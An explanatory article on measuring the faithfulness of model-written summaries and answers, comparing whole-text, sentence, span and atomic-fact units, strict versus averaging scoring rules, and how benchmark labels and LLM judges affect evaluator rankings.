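# Judging the Faithfulness of Generated Text by Sentence or by Atomic Fact, and What Each Costs

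## Faithfulness and the unit of judgment

Language models write summaries of meetings, answers based on retrieved documents, and other texts that are meant to follow a source. Such a text is *faithful* when the source supports every statement in it. To measure faithfulness, an evaluator compares the text with the source and labels it as supported or unsupported. The evaluator must first choose the *unit of judgment*, which is the stretch of text that receives one label. It can be a whole summary, a sentence, or an *atomic fact*, which is a short statement carrying one piece of information. This choice can change the result a great deal. For example, a three-sentence summary with one wrong word can score 0% when judged as a whole, 67% when judged by sentence, and 86% when judged by atomic fact.

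### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is judged only against the source, while *factuality* means truth, judged against a body of knowledge such as Wikipedia or the web. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One summary correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, but the article did not give the year, so this detail was factual but unfaithful. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but false. True additions were fairly rare among the systems of that time. For the best of the four systems, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true.

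An answer can pass one of the two standards and fail the other. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A user gives a model a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might count this as an error because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might accept it as true.

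Much of the literature uses the word *hallucination* both for text that is unfaithful to its source and for text that is untrue. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the term still has no consensus definition. It first meant content unfaithful to a source and later widened to untrue content in general. The meaning of "factuality" also varies. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the fact to check against, which makes "factuality" and "faithfulness" synonyms. The practical test is to ask what the evaluator compares the text with, and Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *HalluLens*.

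Support itself has a blurred edge. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, worked with a definition that accepts whatever the source states, heavily implies or logically entails. "Heavily implies" leaves room for argument. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to pin the boundary down. Let D be the source document, E outside knowledge, and s a sentence of the summary:

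- s is supported if D entails s.
- s is contradicting if D entails the negation of s.
- s is fabricated if D entails neither, and D and E together still do not entail s.
- s is "Out-Dependent" if D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.

In their example of the last class, the source says a golfer wore a green jacket and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. Whether a reader sees this as a paraphrase or an unsupported claim depends on whether they follow golf. About 9% of the model-written sentences in their benchmark fell into this class. Splitting sentences into atomic facts does not remove the problem, since "he won the Masters" is just as debatable on its own as it is inside a sentence.

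Some of the most useful evidence on small units comes from factuality research. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by language models into atomic facts and checked each fact against Wikipedia. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) distinguishes this method from faithfulness checking because it measures precision against world knowledge rather than a supplied document. The distinction is sound, but both kinds of checking have to split text and count the pieces, so lessons about splitting carry over well. Error rates carry over less well because the models in the biography study mostly wrote from memory, and so do costs, because a factuality checker must first find the evidence that a faithfulness checker already has.

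### From the whole text to the atomic fact

The following example is invented. A source document gives this account of a meeting:

> The city council met on 3 May. It voted 6–3 to recommend a ten-acre site for housing, with the final decision due in June. Residents asked about parking.

A model summarizes it as follows:

> The city council met on 3 May. By six votes to three, it approved a ten-acre site for housing. Residents asked about parking.

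The council has only recommended the site, so "approved" is wrong. Everything else is supported.

The largest unit is the whole text, which receives a single *whole-text label*, here "unfaithful". *Sentence labels* divide the summary into three units, and only the second is unfaithful. Krishna and colleagues found the sentences in their long summaries overloaded with information, so they split them into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation. This simple rule produces some pieces that assert nothing without the rest of the sentence, as it would by cutting off "By six votes to three" in the council summary.

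*Decomposition*, the splitting of a text into atomic facts before checking, gives seven units:

1. The city council met.
2. The meeting took place on 3 May.
3. The council approved a site.
4. The vote was six to three.
5. The site covers ten acres.
6. The site is for housing.
7. Residents asked about parking.

The first sentence yields two facts, the second yields four, and the third yields one. Only fact 3 lacks support, so the second sentence is a *mixed sentence*, one that contains both supported and unsupported facts. Decomposition also involves some rewriting, since "it" has become "the council". Another person might have divided the sentence differently, because it is hard to say exactly where one fact ends and the next begins.

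Errors of this kind occur in real data. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) re-examined summary sentences that experts had labelled for the TofuEval dataset. One sentence was labelled "faithful" even though it states that a city will provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing, while the source mentions only a recommendation to approve a term sheet.

Researchers test automatic checkers on labelled collections called benchmarks. Most of these judge units larger than an atomic fact. Ding and colleagues list eleven benchmarks for unfaithfulness, including their own, and none uses atomic facts as its unit. Five label sentences, two label whole responses, two mark spans, one marks words and one judges citations.

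Instead of choosing a fixed unit in advance, annotators can mark spans, highlighting whatever stretch of text is wrong, whether a single word or half a paragraph. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets with human-annotated spans, with 6,461 examples in all. Spans are useful for correcting a text because they show which words need changing. For this reason, *Enoki* (2026) treats spans and claims as complementary, using claims to verify a text and spans to locate the error.

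The difficulty is deciding where a span begins and ends. In the council summary, one annotator might highlight "approved" and another "approved a ten-acre site for housing". Both have found the same error, but the first has marked one of the summary's 23 words and the second has marked six. If the score is the share of unmarked words, the summary is 96% faithful by the first marking and 74% by the second. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared different people's markings of the same English answers. In 22% of the pairs that differed, one person's spans lay inside the other's. Some errors have no natural span. *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a benchmark for medical text, describes answers whose conclusion contradicts the evidence although no particular phrase contains the mistake.

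### The strict rule and the averaging rule

With more than one unit, the evaluator needs a way to turn several labels into one score. Suppose a text has n units, and give unit i the label sᵢ = 1 if the source supports it and sᵢ = 0 if not. Two rules are in common use:

- **Strict rule:** score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)
- **Averaging rule:** score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Under the strict rule a single unsupported unit brings the score down to 0. The averaging rule gives the share of units that are supported. Applied to the council summary, they produce these results:

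| Unit of judgment | Units | Supported | Strict rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Sentence | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Atomic fact | 7 | 6 | 0 | 86% |

The strict score is the same in every row. The size of the unit doesn't affect this score if the evaluator labels each unit correctly and applies the strict rule within it too, because one wrong fact then makes its sentence wrong, and one wrong sentence makes the text wrong. Smaller units can still help the evaluator notice the error. The averaging score depends on the unit even when every label is correct, so readers need to know what the evaluator counted to interpret a figure such as "86% faithful".

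Liu and colleagues propose a strict definition, under which an output counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false. This suits a reader who will act on the text and cannot tell which part to distrust. Min and colleagues object that a strict score hides large differences in quality. In their illustration, a biography with two thirds of its facts supported and another with only a tenth supported would both score zero. They also reject a "partial support" label for mixed sentences, arguing that its meaning is subjective and can lead to low agreement.

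Averaging has its own weakness because it gives every unit the same weight. Both Min and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues state this as an assumption. The assumption fits the council summary poorly, because whether the council approved the site or merely recommended it is the main news of the meeting, yet it counts as much as the parking question. Someone who reads only the score of 86% would think the summary is good and has a small flaw.

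### The unit labelled and the unit reported

The published score often uses a different unit from the one annotators label. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators highlight unsupported spans, but reported the percentage of summaries that contained an error. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in it, and the share of such summaries ranged from 73% to 79% across systems.

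Huang and Lane use a similar rule to convert spans to sentences, counting a sentence as wrong if any marked span overlaps it. They score the same detectors by word and by sentence, using F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-5-mini, prompted to find unsupported spans, scored 0.50 by word and 0.69 by sentence for the same answers. Finding the right sentence is easier than finding the right words, which is why Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing scores across benchmarks with different units.

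The reporting unit can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates both by claim and by response in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 12.9% and 20.6% for GPT-4o. So o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by claim but slightly worse by response. This may be partly because o3 made more claims per response, which gives each response more chances to contain an error. The response rate also counts only major errors, so the two rates differ in more than their unit. These are factuality results, but the same arithmetic applies to faithfulness.

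Labels can be converted only from smaller units to larger ones. An evaluator can work out the three sentence labels and the whole-text label from the seven fact labels, but cannot tell from the label "unfaithful" alone which facts were wrong or how many.

### Who assigns the labels

People or software can do the labelling. *Inter-annotator agreement* is how closely different people's labels for the same material match. Min and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the model that wrote the biographies. Krishna and colleagues instead report how much annotators' scores for the same summary vary.

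An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to decide whether text is supported. Zhang and colleagues had five such judges label each summary sentence as supported or unsupported. On a hand-labelled sample, the judges disagreed with the human annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and the dataset.

With either kind of labeller, moving from one label to seven means more decisions, each of which takes time or computing and can be wrong. This raises three questions for anyone choosing a unit. Why are whole texts and sentences still the usual units, when an error may be in a single fact? Which errors do labels of that size hide? And how much money do smaller units cost, and what new mistakes come from judging facts one at a time?

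## Whole-text labels: why they are common and what they record

Krishna and colleagues surveyed the evaluation methods of 162 papers that appeared between June 2018 and September 2022 and tested summarization models on datasets whose summaries average at least 150 words. Of these papers, 101 used no human judges, and another 17 used them only for short summaries. In 37 of the remaining 44, people judged each long summary as a whole, while 6 used finer units such as sentences. The last paper tested its summaries indirectly, by using them in another task.

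Of the papers that judged whole summaries, 24 had people rate each summary on a scale, and 13 had them compare two summaries and pick the better one. According to Krishna and colleagues, the literature never justifies the choice between whole summaries and finer units. Saving time, effort and money is a plausible reason for judging whole summaries. Twenty papers described human evaluation of long summaries as slow, difficult or expensive, mainly because of the length of the summaries and their sources, and 13 said that it requires experts. A single judgment per summary requires fewer decisions, although the annotator still has to read the source.

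### Why one label is convenient

An evaluator who labels whole texts does not have to divide them, which helps because sentence-splitting software often leaves fragments, especially when the text answers a question rather than summarizes news. This problem barely arises for one-sentence summaries, such as the BBC ones that Maynez and colleagues studied, because the whole-text label is also the sentence label.

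Whole-text labels also suit programs that detect unfaithful text. A detector often has to accept or reject a text, so researchers train it on examples of both kinds and count how often it is right. Researchers trained FactCC, an early detector, on a million pairs of documents and summaries, half consistent and half inconsistent. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that fine-grained human annotations trained detectors more effectively than sentence labels. But few datasets had such annotations.

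*TRUE* (2022), a benchmark of eleven datasets, gives that scarcity as one reason for using a single yes-or-no label per text. A binary label also makes it easy to compare detectors across tasks, and it suits the common practical use of filtering out unfaithful texts. The last reason is that machine translation researchers adopted detailed error annotation only after years of improvement had made coarse labels inadequate, and text generation had not yet reached that stage in 2022. By the same reasoning, finer labels become necessary as models improve.

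Once some datasets in a collection have only whole-text labels, merging them reduces the rest to the same form. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, merged six datasets in this way. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, did the same for longer summaries in a benchmark called DiverSumm. The original annotations varied a good deal:

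| Dataset | What annotators recorded | When the merged label is "consistent" |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | A rating from 1 to 5 for the whole summary | Every expert gave a 5 |
| QAGS | Yes or no for each sentence | A majority accepted every sentence |
| Polytope | Errors of eight types | None of the five accuracy errors appears |
| CLIFF | Wrong words and spans | No span is marked |
| arXiv and GovReport | The share of consistent sentences | Most annotators gave a full score |

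The conversions follow the strict rule and lose information, since a SummEval summary rated 4 gets the same label as one rated 1. The labels also depend on the details of the conversion. *TRUE* and *SummaC* describe the same rule for SummEval, but *TRUE* lists 81.6% of 1,600 summaries as consistent and *SummaC* lists 90.6% of 1,700. The extra hundred summaries cannot explain the gap, which suggests that the two teams applied the rule differently.

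Even the order of the steps can change a label. Three people annotated each summary in FRANK, another of these datasets. *TRUE* takes a majority vote on each sentence, then combines the results using the strict rule. Laban and colleagues instead call a summary consistent if most annotators found no error anywhere in it. Suppose each annotator objects to a different sentence of a three-sentence summary. *TRUE* would label the summary consistent because every sentence passes by two votes to one, while Laban and colleagues would label it inconsistent because all three annotators found an error. Both benchmarks list 33.2% of their FRANK summaries as consistent, so such cases are probably rare in that dataset.

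### Testing whether raters follow the strict rule

People who use these benchmarks assume that a positive label means that every sentence is supported. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues propose that raters instead accept a summary when most of it is right. They had no human sentence labels to compare with the whole-text labels, so they used LLM judges to label the sentences. Their argument runs as follows:

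1. The whole-text labels are meant to follow the strict rule.
2. If raters followed that rule, and a judge labelled sentences accurately enough, the raters' labels would correlate more strongly with the minimum of the judge's sentence labels than with their mean.
3. The five judges were accurate enough.
4. The raters' labels correlate at least as strongly with the mean.
5. So the raters did not follow the strict rule.

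The second premise rests on a proof. Suppose that a summary has M sentences and that each is faithful with probability p, independently of the others. A strict rater gives the label 1 only when all M are faithful. If the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum of its labels is identical to the rater's label, and the correlation between them is 1. The correlation ρ between the rater's label and the mean is lower:

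ρ² = M·p^(M−1) / (1 + p + p² + … + p^(M−1))

For three sentences and p = 0.8, the numerator is 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 and the denominator is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, so ρ² ≈ 0.79 and ρ ≈ 0.89. The mean therefore fits almost as well as the best-fitting rule, even when the rater is perfectly strict.

Judges do make mistakes, and mistakes hurt the minimum more. If a judge is wrong about 10% of sentences, it accepts all three sentences of a wholly faithful summary only 73% of the time (0.9³). In the other 27% of cases the minimum drops to 0, while one mistake lowers the mean only to 0.67. Putting different error rates into the paper's formulas for the same three-sentence summaries gives these correlations with a strict rater's labels:

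| Judge's error rate | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The third premise matters because above about 15%, the mean correlates better even with a strict rater, and the test no longer works. Zhang and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for each benchmark from its summary lengths and an estimate of p.

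### What the judges found

The five judges were open-weight models: Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They labelled sentences from four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm contain summaries written by models. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions and comes from LLM-AggreFact, a collection that *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced. The fourth benchmark is the summarization part of *HaluEval* (2023). To estimate the judges' error rates, an annotator labelled every sentence in 25 texts from each benchmark without seeing the judges' labels or the benchmark's own.

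| Benchmark | Texts | Error threshold | Judges' measured error | Minimum / mean, Qwen3-32B | Judges with a higher correlation for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 17.5% | 12–16% | 0.39 / 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 32.2% | 14–29% | 0.19 / 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | None below 50% | 13–28% | 0.40 / 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | None below 50% | 10–24% | 0.39 / 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

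The mean scored higher for every judge on AggreFact-Other, by up to 0.11, and on HaluEval, by up to 0.12. Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. When Zhang and colleagues used the judges' probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, the number of judges for which the mean scored higher on DiverSumm fell to two of five.

They argue that a small gap between the correlations does not show that a benchmark's labels are unbiased. They support this with a simulation in which some raters apply the strict rule and others, the lenient raters, accept any summary in which at least half the sentences are faithful. When lenient raters gave 60% of the labels on data resembling AggreFact-CNN, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher than the other. When they gave 40% of the labels on data resembling DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal. The simulation shows that the test can miss a large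 bias, so the mixed results do not settle whether the labels in these two benchmarks are biased.

The most direct evidence comes from reading the texts. Zhang and colleagues picked out texts with a positive label in which all five judges had rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the positively labelled texts in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. An annotator then checked the rejected sentences in up to 25 texts per benchmark and confirmed that most were unfaithful:

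- **AggreFact-CNN:** 10 of 13 sentences (77%)
- **AggreFact-Other:** 22 of 28 (79%)
- **DiverSumm:** 5 of 10 (50%)
- **HaluEval:** 24 of 27 (89%)

Some of these are plain mistakes. One summary says that Barcelona are six points clear in the league, while the article says that the team's manager is six games away from the title. Others are text left over from web pages, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. Three of the four DiverSumm examples in the paper are leftovers of this kind, including a notice that a report "will be updated as events warrant". A rater who ignores such a line may not consider it a claim about the source.

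The percentages cover only sentences that all five judges had already rejected, so they are not error rates for the benchmarks. Only 15 positively labelled summaries in AggreFact-CNN and 11 in DiverSumm met the condition.

### Weak points in the test

The evidence that the judges were accurate enough is thin. After the annotator set aside unclear sentences, 82 remained for AggreFact-CNN, 28 for AggreFact-Other, 226 for DiverSumm and 90 for HaluEval. On AggreFact-CNN, all five estimated error rates fall below the threshold of 17.5%, but the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals lie between 22% and 26%. These figures, from the paper's appendix, contradict its main text, according to which every interval stays below the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because the estimate of p comes from the same few sentences.

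Another problem with AggreFact-Other is that the annotator marked 54% of its sampled pieces as unclear or as fragments. Zhang and colleagues excluded these when they measured the judges' errors, but the judges still had to label fragments in the main experiment, where they were instructed to answer "not faithful" when in doubt. A single rejected fragment lowers the minimum to 0, regardless of the rest of the text.

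The proof also assumes that the sentences of a summary are right or wrong independently, but errors may cluster, for instance when a model misunderstands what an article is about. Suppose half of a set of two-sentence summaries are entirely faithful, the other half are entirely unfaithful, and a strict rater labels them all correctly. If the judge is wrong about 20% of sentences, the rater's labels have a correlation of 0.73 with the mean of the judge's sentence scores and 0.63 with the minimum. The mean correlates better even though the rater did not average anything. The formulas also use a single value of p for each benchmark, while DiverSumm mixes three-sentence summaries of meetings with fifteen-sentence summaries of government reports.

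To check for clustering, Zhang and colleagues also calculated correlations with the *maximum* of the sentence labels, which is 1 if even one sentence is faithful. No sensible rater would use that rule, so the maximum should do badly, and on most of the data it does. On AggreFact-Other, however, it beat the minimum for all five judges. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.23 with the maximum and 0.07 with the minimum. This result is stronger evidence of the minimum's weakness on fragmented or uniform texts than of how people assign labels.

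Laban and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2021. Their detector scores each summary sentence by its best match in the source and then combines the scores. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) against the merged labels of their six datasets was 72.1% with the mean, 69.1% with the maximum and 68.8% with the minimum. They point out that using extreme values makes a method sensitive to noise in the underlying scores. Averaging reduces that noise, so it can improve agreement with any labels, including strict ones.

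Finally, a rater can depart from the strict rule without averaging. Suppose a rater tries to reject every summary with an error but overlooks each unsupported sentence half the time. With three sentences, p = 0.8 and a perfect judge, the rater's labels correlate at 0.63 with the mean and 0.62 with the minimum. The rater is less likely to miss every error in a summary with three errors than in a summary with one, so the labels track the number of errors. The correlations cannot distinguish this inattention from a deliberate tolerance for small errors. The difference matters for improving the labels, because clearer instructions might stop raters from tolerating small errors but would do less about errors they fail to see.

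### Labels that nobody gave to a whole text

The abstract of *Averaging Bias* says that most faithfulness benchmarks collect only one global label per summary. The paper's appendix, which traces each dataset's labels to their origin, gives a different picture of the four benchmarks it tests:

| Benchmark | Ratings of a whole summary | Labels from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 399 (SummEval) | 618, from marked spans and finer error annotations |
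| AggreFact-Other | None clearly | 644, mostly from judgments of single sentences or claims |
| DiverSumm | 180 (MultiNews and QMSum) | 293 from sentence labels, 90 from expert error annotations |
| HaluEval | None | 20,000 constructed examples |

HaluEval's summarization labels come from how the dataset was built, not from raters. Its builders took news articles with their published summaries, counted those summaries as faithful, and had ChatGPT write a false version of each. An unsupported sentence in a published summary therefore shows that the builders' assumption was wrong, but not how people judge summaries. Relatedly, *MiniCheck* left HaluEval out of its collection because deliberately planted errors do not resemble the ones models make by accident.

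Another reason the texts in AggreFact-Other are a poor test is that more than half of them come from ExpertQA, where experts judged answers one sentence at a time. Many of the texts are therefore single sentences or claims that software later cut in two. Another 224 texts come from RAGTruth, which has labels for whole responses as well as for spans, but LLM-AggreFact turns these labels into labels for claims.

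Without HaluEval, the benchmarks contain 2,224 texts, and 579 of them (26%) have labels that clearly began as ratings of a whole summary. Adding the 158 from Polytope and ChemSumm, where annotators recorded errors in a summary, raises the share to 33%. Most of the other labels follow the strict rule because the conversion labels a whole summary inconsistent if an annotator marks any span as wrong, even if the rest is good. If such a summary has a positive label but contains an error, the annotators probably missed it or did not consider it an error.

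This considerably weakens the claim about raters. The two benchmarks with uniform results contain few or no whole-text ratings, and the two with such ratings gave mixed results. Separate correlations for SummEval, MultiNews and QMSum would be a fairer test, but the paper reports each benchmark only as a whole. Its additional analysis of errors inside sentences avoids the problem, since people labelled those sentences directly. The manual review gives good support to the narrower claim that texts with positive labels can contain unsupported statements, which does not depend on how the labels were produced.

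When people rate whole summaries, the instructions may lead them to average across the text. In the guide that Krishna and colleagues gave their raters, scores run from 0 to 5, and a 5 means that "most or all" of the summary is correct. A rater who follows this guide can give a 5 to a long summary with one wrong date. If a benchmark then converts every 5 to "faithful", the label means something stricter than the rater intended.

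### Ranking evaluators against these labels

Researchers usually rank automatic evaluators by how well they agree with human labels. If a summary contains an error but its label is positive, an evaluator that catches the error loses credit and one that misses it gains credit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can rank higher by averaging as the labels do, without checking any better. Wrong labels matter most when the evaluators' scores are close. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, note that many new systems differ only slightly on AggreFact, and cite an earlier finding that at least 6% of its labels are wrong.

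Zhong and Litman tested an alternative on four collections of long-document summaries in which annotators had labelled sentences or clauses. From these labels they calculated two reference scores for each summary, a binary one by the strict rule and a continuous one by the averaging rule. They ranked eleven evaluators by how well they matched each score, using AUC for the binary score and correlation for the continuous one. AUC is the probability that an evaluator scores a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one.

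On two of the collections, DiverSumm and UniSumEval, the rankings were similar, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.99. On the other two they were unrelated, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.09. On one of these, a set of legal and medical summaries, Google's Gemini ranked last of the eleven when Zhong and Litman used the binary score and first when they used the continuous score. On the other, the summaries that Krishna and colleagues collected, an evaluator called InFusE had the highest AUC and the lowest correlation.

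One reason is that strict scores lose detail, which Min and colleagues object to. An evaluator that gives a low score to anything flawed separates perfect summaries from the rest very well but doesn't distinguish a slightly flawed summary from a hopeless one. The choice of statistic adds to the disagreement. AUC and balanced accuracy both use the binary labels, yet their rankings had a correlation of −0.02 on the summaries from Krishna and colleagues.

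Zhong and Litman recommend continuous scores for long summaries, provided that most sentences in the dataset are not inconsistent. This is sound advice for measuring how much of a text is supported. But both sides of their comparison are averages, since they also averaged the evaluators' sentence scores. A high correlation does not show that an evaluator can confirm that a text is free of errors. The strict rule is still the right one for that purpose, and the labels should come from annotators who checked each unit, since annotators who judged the text by overall impression may have missed the unit that was wrong.

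Continuous scores also become less informative as models improve. For summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1, ten of the eleven evaluators had no significant correlation with the human scores, and the other, Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.14. Most sentences in these summaries are supported, so the score depends on a few subtle errors. Zhong and Litman therefore advise looking beyond summary-level correlations and trying to locate the specific errors.

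## Sentence labels and the errors inside them

A sentence label narrows an error down to a line or two of text. Three benchmarks label the faithfulness of machine-written summaries this way. For *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists mark each summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the transcript of an interview or a city council meeting. For *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked three crowd workers per sentence whether it contained a factual error, across nine kinds of text, from news to science fiction. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) did much the same with six kinds of text in English and Chinese for MSumBench, the benchmark presented in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*.

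Language models helped the crowd workers. In UniSumEval, the workers saw a model's verdict on the sentence, with the most similar parts of the source highlighted. In MSumBench, one model generated an argument that the sentence was faithful, another generated an argument that it was not, and a third reviewed both and proposed a label. Two experts relabelled samples from both benchmarks. Against their labels, the crowd labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% for MSumBench and 80.1% for UniSumEval.

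To turn sentence labels into summary scores, TofuEval uses the strict rule, and the other two benchmarks use the averaging rule.

### Why evaluators choose sentences

Software can split a text into sentences with very little computation and get the same result every time. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) chose sentences as their unit "for simplicity and reproducibility" because there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim. They acknowledged that a sentence often contains several claims, and left finer units to later work.

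Annotators can also read a sentence without anyone rewriting it first. The linguists who labelled TofuEval could see the whole summary, so they could tell what "it" or "the proposal" referred to.

Another reason to label sentences is that AI search engines attach their citations to them. The TREC 2024 RAG Track, a shared test of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, required every team to divide its answers into sentences and list the sources for each. This let Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues compare each sentence with the passage it cited (*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, 2025). However, Liu, Zhang and Liang point out that a citation that follows two statements may apply to both or only to the second.

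Splitting is only this easy when the text consists of proper sentences. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) split accounts of hospital stays both into sentences and into atomic facts. In the accounts written by doctors, 19.8% of sentences could not be judged, mostly because they were incomplete or vague, though some were instructions or questions, which are neither true nor false. Only 0.4% of the atomic facts that a language model extracted from the same accounts had such problems. Accounts written by a language model caused little trouble with either method, so this drawback matters less for the texts that faithfulness evaluators usually check. Across all the accounts, there were 4,182 sentences and 9,108 atomic facts, so using atomic facts required about 2.2 times as many judgments.

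### How often sentences are mixed

In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied in 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The 40% is the best-known figure for mixed sentences, but it comes from an old model writing mostly from memory, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes. Sentences with several facts are common elsewhere too. When Zhang and colleagues split the sentences of TofuEval and MSumBench in 2026, they obtained averages of 4.7 and 5.0 facts, and 99.4% of the sentences contained at least two, so almost any of them could be mixed.

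Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WICE*, measured mixing in text written by people. They took sentences from Wikipedia, which they call claims, together with the web pages cited for them. GPT-3.5 split each claim into subclaims, and crowd workers compared each subclaim with the cited pages. A claim counted as supported if all its subclaims were supported, as not supported if none had any support, and as partially supported in every other case. The development set gave these results:

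| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
| Whole claim | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |

More than half of the claims were partially supported. A strict label for each claim would show that 67% failed, but not that most of those had some support.

These rates are not typical of Wikipedia because Kamoi and colleagues wanted difficult cases. They removed claims with only one subclaim and claims that an automatic checker found fully supported, and only 16.3% of the original claims remained after all the filtering. Splitting a claim does not always isolate an error, since 18.2% of the subclaims in the table were themselves only partially supported.

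### How small error rates add up

Suppose a text contains k facts, each supported with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are supported is p × p × … × p, or p^k, so the probability of at least one error is 1 − p^k. This grows quickly with k:

| Share of facts with an error | Sentence of 3 facts | Sentence of 5 facts | Response of 30 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
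| 1% | 3% | 5% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 96% |

A model that gets 99% of its facts right would put at least one error in 26% of its 30-fact responses (1 − 0.99³⁰). Comparing models by sentence can also be misleading. If two models both get 5% of their facts wrong, but one writes three facts per sentence and the other five, 14% of the first model's sentences will contain an error and 23% of the second's, so the first looks more faithful only because it puts fewer facts in each sentence.

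Real errors are not fully independent. Kamoi and colleagues report an average of 3.0 subclaims per claim, with 55.8% of subclaims supported. If errors were independent, about 17% of claims would be fully supported (0.558³). The observed figure was 33%, which suggests that errors cluster, so that some claims have several and others have none.

This comparison is rough, partly because claims vary in length. The development set has 949 subclaims for 349 claims, an average of 2.7, which raises the expected figure to about 20%. Variation around that average raises it further, because short claims are more likely to be fully supported than long ones. But the filtering left only claims with two to six subclaims, and the highest figure any mixture with that average can give is 26%, when every claim has either two or six. Differences in length therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Independence would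 also leave about 3% of claims with no support, but the actual share was 12.3%. One likely reason is that some cited pages have little to do with the sentence that cites them, so all its subclaims fail together.

Errors in different sentences of a summary seem to cluster less. On the main topics of the interviews in TofuEval, the five summarizing models made errors in an average of 17.5% of sentences and 37.2% of summaries. The benchmark's summaries average 2.7 sentences, so if errors were independent across sentences, about 40% of summaries would contain one. The formula is a reasonable guide here, though clustering makes it overstate the share of texts with an error.

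### Errors in sentences that people accepted

A mixed sentence does less harm if the annotator notices the unsupported part and rejects the sentence. Zhang and colleagues examined how often annotators miss it by extending their analysis of whole-text labels to single sentences. They used 4,903 sentences from TofuEval and 5,367 from MSumBench, all with human labels. A language model split the sentences into subclaims without seeing the source, and the same five LLM judges then checked each subclaim.

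The human sentence labels correlated more strongly with the mean of the subclaim labels than with the minimum, for every judge and both datasets. The difference was 0.11 to 0.16 on TofuEval and 0.03 to 0.10 on MSumBench. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people average within sentences too, but mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern. Suppose each sentence has five subclaims, 20% of sentences contain an error, and the annotators are perfectly strict. The mean would still correlate better than the minimum if a judge were wrong about more than roughly 4% of subclaims, according to the formulas from the whole-text analysis. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the judges' error rates on subclaims, but the rates on whole sentences were 10% to 29%.

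The manual review is more informative. Zhang and colleagues picked out sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had rejected at least one subclaim. They read ten from each dataset and counted an error only if the sentence really made the rejected claim and the source did not support it. Multiplying the share of flagged sentences by the share of confirmed cases gives an estimate of how many accepted sentences contain an error:

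| | TofuEval | MSumBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sentences flagged by all five judges | 13.9% | 9.8% |
| Flagged sentences confirmed as errors | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Implied share of accepted sentences with an error | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 2–10% | 2–8% |

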